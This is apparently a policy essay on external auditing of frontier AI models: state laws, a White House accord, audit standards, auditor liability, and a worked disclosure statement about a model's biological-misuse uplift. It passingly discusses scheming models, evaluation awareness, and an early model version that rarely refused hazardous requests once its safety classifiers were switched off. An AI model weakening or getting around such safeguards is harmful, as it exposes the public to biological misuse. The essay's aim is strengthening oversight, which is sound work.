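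The second law, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the same agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Each organization must report every year on its methods and changes to its funding. If it redacts part of a document, the published version must describe and justify the redaction where possible, and the organization must keep the full text for five years. This redaction rule resembles METR's redaction statement, but it covers the organization's annual report about itself, not its audits of particular models.

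Developers don't have to hire one of these organizations. The software trade group BSA welcomed the amendment that made this clear, but still argued that a state framework was premature. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while BSA opposed them because national and international standards were still developing. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a weaker reason to delay requiring auditors to explain their reasoning, since readers depend most on that explanation when there is no settled standard to check the conclusion against.

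California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers rather than their auditors. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model. A developer could comply by writing that METR reviewed its report, without disclosing that METR rejected the report's main argument. But the law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so describing a disagreement as an endorsement might violate it. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

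New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, places similar duties on large developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. An early draft would have required a yearly outside audit, but the final law doesn't.

### The White House accord

In late September 2026, the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company promises to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The results go to a committee of independent board members.

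These terms cover few of the judgments that matter most. An auditor might find that every control works as designed and still believe the model is dangerous, because the company designed the controls for the wrong threat. The accord doesn't require the auditor to give that opinion, though the quoted terms don't prevent it.

In early December, the companies agreed on deadlines. They will hire external auditors by December 31 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by January 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the pledges remain voluntary.

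The accord's terms require independence but set no qualifications. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance services and would gain from an accreditation rule, but the question still needs an answer. Congress may eventually provide one. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) quote a line in the accord that says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

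### Voluntary standards and proposals

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, applies to organizations that certify companies' systems for managing AI. It builds on a general standard for certifiers, under which auditors must record each failure against a specific requirement and cite the evidence. Somebody who didn't conduct the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. Both rules are worth copying, but they suit failures to meet existing requirements. An auditor who thought that a company met every requirement but that its model was still too dangerous to release would have no obvious place to record that judgment.

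The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. The conditions mainly govern the relationship between evaluator and developer. Evaluators need them to explain freely why their judgment departs from a standardized evaluation, but they don't specify how good the explanation must be.

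In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues go further and propose that every audit report follow a standard structure that includes the auditor's reasoning, conclusions and level of assurance. Boards, executives and some regulators would get the full report, and the public could get a redacted version. Auditors could define their own measures instead of only checking the company's preferred ones. Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one no longer held. For example, if METR's agreement about a model depended on weeks of public use without a major incident, such an incident would cancel it.

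The proposed assurance levels should not be taken as a measure of accuracy, since blind tests of AI auditors showed that better access doesn't guarantee it. At the second level, the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements. An auditor who departs from the tests at this level still needs to give reasons.

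The audit card proposed by Staufer and colleagues, a template for the context readers need to interpret an evaluation, would probably reveal the most about an auditor's departure from standardized evaluations. Evaluators state their justifications, assumptions and limitations, then describe who they are, what they tested and how, what access they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. The justifications cover how evaluators interpret results as well as how they choose methods, so an evaluator who filled in the card honestly would have to explain why a bad score didn't lead to a bad verdict.

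Few evaluators report this much. When the team scored the 20 evaluation reports it studied from 0 to 2 on each item, only four got full marks for justifications. Only seven included anything about access and resources, and none covered them thoroughly. Only three included any information about how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and all three came from developers. The seven reports by METR, Apollo and the UK institute scored zero on that item. The scores measure openness rather than quality, so evaluators who had no outside review could still get full marks for review if they disclosed and justified this. The team also studied 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks, and found that most gave little guidance on rigorous reporting.

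| Instrument and status | Who discloses | What | To whom | Reasons for a departure? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary, under a binding law) | Developer | Why risks are acceptable; outside evaluators' reports | EU AI Office | No | Fine on the developer |
| Digital Services Act (in force) | Auditor, through the platform | Methods, findings and opinion | Regulators and public | Only for reaching no opinion | Fine on the platform |
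| California SB 53 (in force) | Developer | Safety framework; role of outside evaluators | Public | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California AB 1405 (registration required from 2029) | Auditor | Results, their basis and limits | Audited company | Not expressly | Removal from the registry |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Designated organization | Methods, funding changes and redactions | State agency and legislature | No | Loss of designation |
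| New York RAISE Act (due in January 2027) | Developer | Safety framework and incidents | State and public | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Auditor or evaluator | Whether controls work as intended | Board committee | No | None |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (voluntary) | Certification body | Failures against set requirements | Audited company | No | Loss of accreditation |
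| Assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues (proposal) | Auditor | Scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning | Board, some regulators; redacted version for the public | Implied | Loss of accreditation |
| Audit card of Staufer and colleagues (proposal) | Evaluator | Justifications, assumptions, limits and context | Left open | Implied | None |

### Refusing reports and disciplining auditors

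The easiest way to enforce a duty to explain departures is to send back reports that don't comply. A regulator or board committee could refuse to count an audit towards a release decision until the auditor lists every departure and the reasons for it. This takes days rather than years, and nobody has to decide whether the auditor was right.

A developer that wants to avoid an alarming report could also send it back over a missing paragraph. An incomplete report should therefore be able to delay a release but never to support one. If the auditor has raised a serious concern, the developer should have to respond to it while the auditor completes the explanation.

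Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American company auditors, with the power to revoke accreditation. It could use this power against an auditor that repeatedly hides departures from standardized evaluations, but may rarely do so because the sanction is so severe. Only a few organizations can judge whether a frontier model is scheming, and removing one over a poorly explained departure would leave the public with less scrutiny of these models. Smaller penalties, such as a published correction or an outside check of the auditor's next report, would be easier to impose.

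Under California's SB 813, the agency's procedures for suspending an organization must consider failures "to adhere to appropriate standards" and failures to keep adequate documentation. An auditor who hid a departure could fairly be faulted for poor documentation, but an auditor who openly rejected a misleading score could also be faulted for not following standards. The agency should specify that a departure the auditor discloses and gives reasons for is not a failure to adhere to standards.

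Accountants can be disciplined individually and lose the licence they need to practise, but most AI auditors have no such licence. AB 1405 preserves this difference by treating accountants who follow their own profession's standards as meeting most of its requirements, and by sending complaints about them to the state accountancy board. An accountant who produced a misleading audit could therefore lose their licence, while an engineer who made the same mistake would risk their firm's registration.

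### Liability for false assurance

People harmed by a system might also sue the auditor who called it safe. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), however, New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue accountants for a careless audit prepared for someone else, because the accountants could then owe unlimited sums to unlimited numbers of strangers. The court left them liable for fraud, which could include giving an opinion on grounds too flimsy for anyone to genuinely believe it.

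In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company's sincere opinion in a share offering can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. By analogy, an auditor who honestly believes a model is safe could mislead readers by not disclosing that the standard tests suggested otherwise. The case concerned securities law, so it doesn't settle what AI auditors owe the public.

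Evidence from finance suggests that the effect of liability on auditors depends on the rules. The usual objection to liability, which one commenter raised with NTIA, is that it will push auditors to follow the score. But the threat of being sued apparently encouraged company auditors to give warnings. In 1995 Congress made it harder to sue them for securities fraud, and Marshall Geiger and Kannan Raghunandan found that auditors of companies that later went bankrupt were less likely to have warned of trouble after the change.

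More liability doesn't necessarily produce better warnings. In 2010 Congress exposed credit rating agencies to more lawsuits. The agencies responded by refusing to let companies quote their ratings in the offering documents for new bonds, and the SEC had to suspend a disclosure rule within days to keep part of the market open. Valentin Dimitrov and two colleagues later found that the agencies began giving lower ratings and more false warnings, and that investors learned less from their downgrades. AI auditors who fear lawsuits might likewise refuse to publish, or call every model risky.

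An auditor is most likely to withhold a well-founded warning when the law protects anyone who follows the standard test. Suppose the tests indicate that a system is safe, but the auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that it is dangerous. If the auditor endorses the results and the system is dangerous, victims will sue for $50 million. Warning the public would cost the auditor $1 million in lost work.

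- If courts hold the auditor liable in half of such cases, endorsing the tests has an expected cost of 0.30 × 0.5 × $50 million = $7.5 million. The auditor should warn.
- If following the standard is such a good defence that courts hold the auditor liable in only one case in 50, the expected cost is 0.30 × 0.02 × $50 million = $0.3 million. The auditor saves money by keeping quiet.

The numbers are invented, but they show why a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who meet certain conditions, can do harm if the conditions are wrong. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours for good-faith auditing that depend on following established best practice. If best practice comes to mean accepting the score, auditors who stay silent about their doubts will be the safest. The protection should instead go to auditors who disclose a departure from the score, give their reasons and keep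 the contrary evidence on file, and auditors who hide a departure should lose it. A court could apply this test by reading the file, without deciding whether the auditor's judgment was correct.

Protecting developers from liability is riskier still. An early draft of SB 813 gave developers a defence against injury claims if an approved private body had certified their model. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that they had taken reasonable care, and the final law dropped the protection. It says that an audit performed under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a claim. This was a sensible change, because a certificate that blocks lawsuits is worth a lot of money and developers would have looked for the auditor most willing to grant one.

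### Stock wording and checks on files

Even with well-designed penalties, auditors may learn to satisfy the duty with lawyer-approved phrases that could appear in a report on any model, such as "We considered the possibility of evaluation awareness and exercised professional judgment."

Regulators have made company auditors publish more of their reasoning. Since 2019, American auditors of large companies have had to describe "critical audit matters", which are those that required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment. The auditor must explain what made each matter critical and how the audit dealt with it. Britain introduced a similar rule in 2013. Elizabeth Gutierrez and colleagues found no clear sign that the British reports changed how investors reacted or improved audits. Clive Lennox and colleagues later suggested that one reason may be that investors already knew about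 most of the risks auditors described.

We should therefore not expect too much from published reasons. They may be more useful in AI audits, because the public usually doesn't know what an embedded auditor has seen. But a paragraph about the general difficulty of testing AI would add as little as the British reports did.

An overseer can discourage stock wording by checking some files at random and comparing the published reasons with the auditor's notes. Even if the overseer picks only 10% of files, an auditor who writes 20 empty explanations has an 88% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.9^20). Some evidence suggests that such checks work. Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whom American inspectors could visit with others whose governments barred the inspectors. Those open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients'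 controls.

The auditor must not know in advance which files the overseer will choose. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million after some of its staff used leaked inspection plans to revise the files for some of the audits due to be examined. California's registry law provides for investigations after complaints but not for routine checks, which is a more basic gap. The agency can write regulations before registration becomes compulsory in 2029, and random inspections would be worth including if the law allows them.

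### Who can afford to comply

Deep audits are already expensive. A news summary on the California State Senate website reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in model access, which OpenAI provided free. METR used a model from the family involved in the attack. If a small nonprofit also needs lawyers to approve every explanation, it may depend even more on the developer or leave the work to firms like Accenture.

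Financial auditing suggests this worry is realistic. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing American public companies between 2001 and 2008, during which Congress made oversight much stricter. On average, those that left had done poorer work than the small auditors that stayed, so investors may have benefited. A similar benefit is less likely in AI auditing, where small nonprofits have produced the most detailed public reviews and the large firms are newcomers.

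One remedy is to let auditors explain minor departures briefly. If a departure changes the odds of danger by less than a factor of two and doesn't affect the decision, the auditor could identify the test, their estimate and the main reason in a few lines. Auditors would give a full explanation only for larger departures and for any that moved a system across a threshold.

The limit should apply to the total change, because small adjustments compound. An auditor who makes four adjustments in the same direction, each by a factor of 1.5, has changed the odds about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). If each adjustment had its own limit, the auditor could file four short notes without ever explaining why a 20% risk had become 5%.

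## A disclosure statement filled in for one case

Auditors have no standard form for explaining a departure, but a workable one fits in a short table. This example concerns whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, could help someone with no laboratory training make a virus. A written test suggests that it could help a lot, but a reviewer thinks the practical help would be smaller. The studies are real, but the reviewer, the reading rule and the probabilities are invented for illustration.

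### The written test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 279 difficult questions about practical virology, many of which ask how to fix an experiment that has gone wrong. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model did equally well on a newer version of the test that is harder to pass by shortcuts. Saturation isn't a reason to distrust this score, since 61% leaves room for improvement. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology had quickly saturated, but that the VCT was an exception.

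The score reflects what the model knows. An ordinary user would get less from it, because SecureBio left out questions that the model refused to answer and tested a version without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a different model, cautions that the VCT measures knowledge relevant to risk rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

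A statement also has to specify the version of the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that the reports on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had used an early set of questions, and that Google's report left out the human baseline.

The VCT has no well-known rule for interpreting its scores. A co-author of the laboratory trial described below recalls in a post for METR (2026) that companies used to take some reassurance when models scored below experts on biology tests. That practice doesn't cover a model that scores far above the experts. In this example, the developer and the reviewer agreed beforehand that any model that beats the experts has a 60% chance of at least doubling a novice's success in the laboratory.

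### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured practical help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, then worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the work didn't know which group it came from.

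The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group succeeded at all three. The table combines the ratios from the trial paper with success rates on individual tasks from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial.

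| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| First core task | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Warm-up task | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Extension task | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

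Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. However, the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at the first core task. That difference was significant, but the researchers didn't adjust for making several comparisons. When they later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

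The trial found no clear gain from AI in the laboratory, which surprised most experts. In a companion survey, specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. Participants could use o3, which had already outperformed 94% of virologists on written questions in their own specialties. The trial's result is the best argument for the reviewer's departure, because the models it tested had also beaten experts on written tests.

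### Evidence on the other side

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied novices doing biology tasks on a computer, including the VCT. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. Only ten people took the written tests, and none of the tasks involved laboratory work, so these results are compatible with the trial's. But they do show that novices can get useful answers from AI.

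Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the conversations and notebooks from the trial. They found that the 2025 models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. For one task, 56 people in the AI group were originally counted as having asked for the right materials, and 12 of them succeeded. According to the notebooks, only 29 people had followed a plan that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), instead of 21% (12 of 56). Bad advice seems to have held people back in addition to poor lab technique, and newer models give better advice.

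### The completed statement

The invented reviewer files this statement:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Standard result and reading rule | GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the full VCT, without classifiers and leaving out refusals, against 21.6% for experts. Under the agreed rule, this implies a 60% chance that the model would at least double a novice's success at the three core tasks. |
| Conclusion and confidence | The model would give novices much less practical help than its score suggests. The reviewer puts the chance of at least a doubling at 20%. |
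| Size of the departure | The odds fall from 1.5 to 0.25, a sixfold reduction. |
| Evidence relied on | In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks, against 5 of 76 without it. The trial used models from mid-2025. |
| Method | The reviewer noted the 60% first, then read the trial. The reviewer assumed that newer models would show the same gap between written scores and practical help. |
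| Contrary evidence | Zhang and colleagues found large gains on computer-based tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid some mistakes that held participants back. |
| Track record | None. Nobody has compared this reviewer's predictions with the results of laboratory trials. |
| Conflicts and access | The reviewer has no financial tie to the developer. The reviewer read only public documents and did not use the model. |
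| Redactions | None. The developer had no right to edit or block the statement. |
| Dissent | A second reviewer put the chance at 45%, because newer models give better advice. |
| What would change the conclusion | A repeat of the trial with current models in which the AI group succeeded at least twice as often as the internet group. |

### What a critical reader would attack

The trial doesn't support a sixfold reduction in the odds. Nine people completed the core tasks, four of them from the AI group. If AI made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group, and exactly four would come from the AI group about 24% of the time. If AI doubled success, about two-thirds of the nine should come from the AI group, and exactly four would do so about 10% of the time. The result is therefore about 2.4 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled success,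 which lowers the risk from 60% to about 38% by the likelihood-ratio method. The rest of the drop, to 20%, is the reviewer's own judgment, and the track record field gives no reason to trust it.

The trial was also too small to find a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculated afterwards that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect, such as a fourfold gain. Readers can see the problem from the counts in the evidence field, "4 of 77" and "5 of 76", because one or two more successes would have changed the comparison. The field should have given the confidence interval too.

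The age of the models is a bigger problem. The reviewer disclosed it and stated the assumption that connects the old models to the new one, so a reader can compare that assumption with the findings of Rodriguez and colleagues, which count against it. Those findings don't prove that a new trial would find more help, since better advice may not be enough. But the reviewer gives no evidence that the gap will stay as wide, which the dissenting colleague evidently noticed.

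The contrary evidence field lists two outside studies but leaves out the trial's own signs of a benefit, such as the 21 of 22 steps, which a reader would have to open the paper to find. SecureBio created the VCT and its staff worked on both outside studies, so a reader shouldn't treat the VCT and these studies as three independent sources.

The conflicts field covers the reviewer's conflicts but not those affecting the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. AI companies would presumably welcome a finding that their models give little help. Advance registration and blind assessment make it unlikely that this influenced the result, and the funders had no authority over the design, but the statement should have mentioned the Forum's involvement.

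Finally, novices aren't the only people who might misuse a model. The METR post points out that the trial directly addressed only one threat, and that studies of AI helping teams of experts would be much harder to run. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people may get more from AI because they can recognize a wrong answer and ask better questions. Researchers can test people at several skill levels, as in the randomized hacking trial with 157 participants described in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

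Some of the trial's limits support the reviewer's judgment. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so a real novice would face more obstacles. But the METR post warns that trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it well. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

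### A narrower conclusion

The trial is much better evidence against the reading rule than it is for a low estimate of the risk from GPT-6.2 Astra. It showed that models can beat experts on paper without clearly helping novices in the laboratory. It didn't measure how much a 2026 model would help them. The reviewer could therefore rewrite the conclusion:

> The VCT score does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra would substantially help a novice in the laboratory. In a 2025 trial, models that also beat experts on written virology questions gave novices no clear advantage. However, the trial did not include this model and was too small to rule out a doubling of novices' success. The reviewer estimates a 50% chance that the model would at least double novices' success, compared with 60% under the reading rule. This conclusion does not cover people with laboratory training.

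The departure has shrunk from a factor of 6 to a factor of 1.5. The reviewer chose 1.5 instead of 2.4 to allow for the newer models. That choice is still a judgment, but a much smaller one. The dissenter's 45% was closer to what the evidence supports than the reviewer's original 20%.

A company could have quoted the first version of the statement as a reason to weaken its safeguards against biological misuse. The second version doesn't support that, because a 50% chance of substantially helping novices is still high, but it does give the company a reason to pay for another trial. The first trial cost $1.9 million and kept a team of four busy for more than a year, and four frontier models came out while participants were in the laboratory. The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether people are still interpreting the written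 tests correctly.

### A reviewer more alarmed than the tests

The same form works for a reviewer who thinks a model is more dangerous than its scores suggest. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only about three points higher on the VCT than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio found no distinct step change in its abilities in biology. A rule based on knowledge scores alone would treat the two models as about equally risky.

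But SecureBio's most serious finding was about safeguards. With the outer classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests in one test of hazardous tasks, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. Suppose an invented second reviewer concludes from this that the early version is more dangerous than its predecessor. Several fields would change:

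- **Evidence relied on.** The refusal rate comes from a repeatable test, so the reviewer's track record matters less than it did for the prediction about novices. The reviewer is departing from the knowledge scores, not from testing in general.
- **Contrary evidence.** Versions with full production safeguards refused every request throughout, so an attacker would first have to get around the classifiers.
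- **Conflicts and access.** This reviewer needs access to unreleased versions and should give the dates and terms. SecureBio reports that it received access on October 26, and that OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's abilities but left SecureBio in control of its methods.
- **Redactions.** The reviewer should withhold the hazardous requests to protect the public, and say that this is the reason.
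- **What would change the conclusion.** A new version that refuses the same requests with the classifiers off would remove the concern.

OpenAI supplied such a version after SecureBio's interim report, and that version refused every request. The reviewer should then withdraw the warning about the new version but leave the original entry on file with its date, so that the entry doesn't later look like a false alarm.
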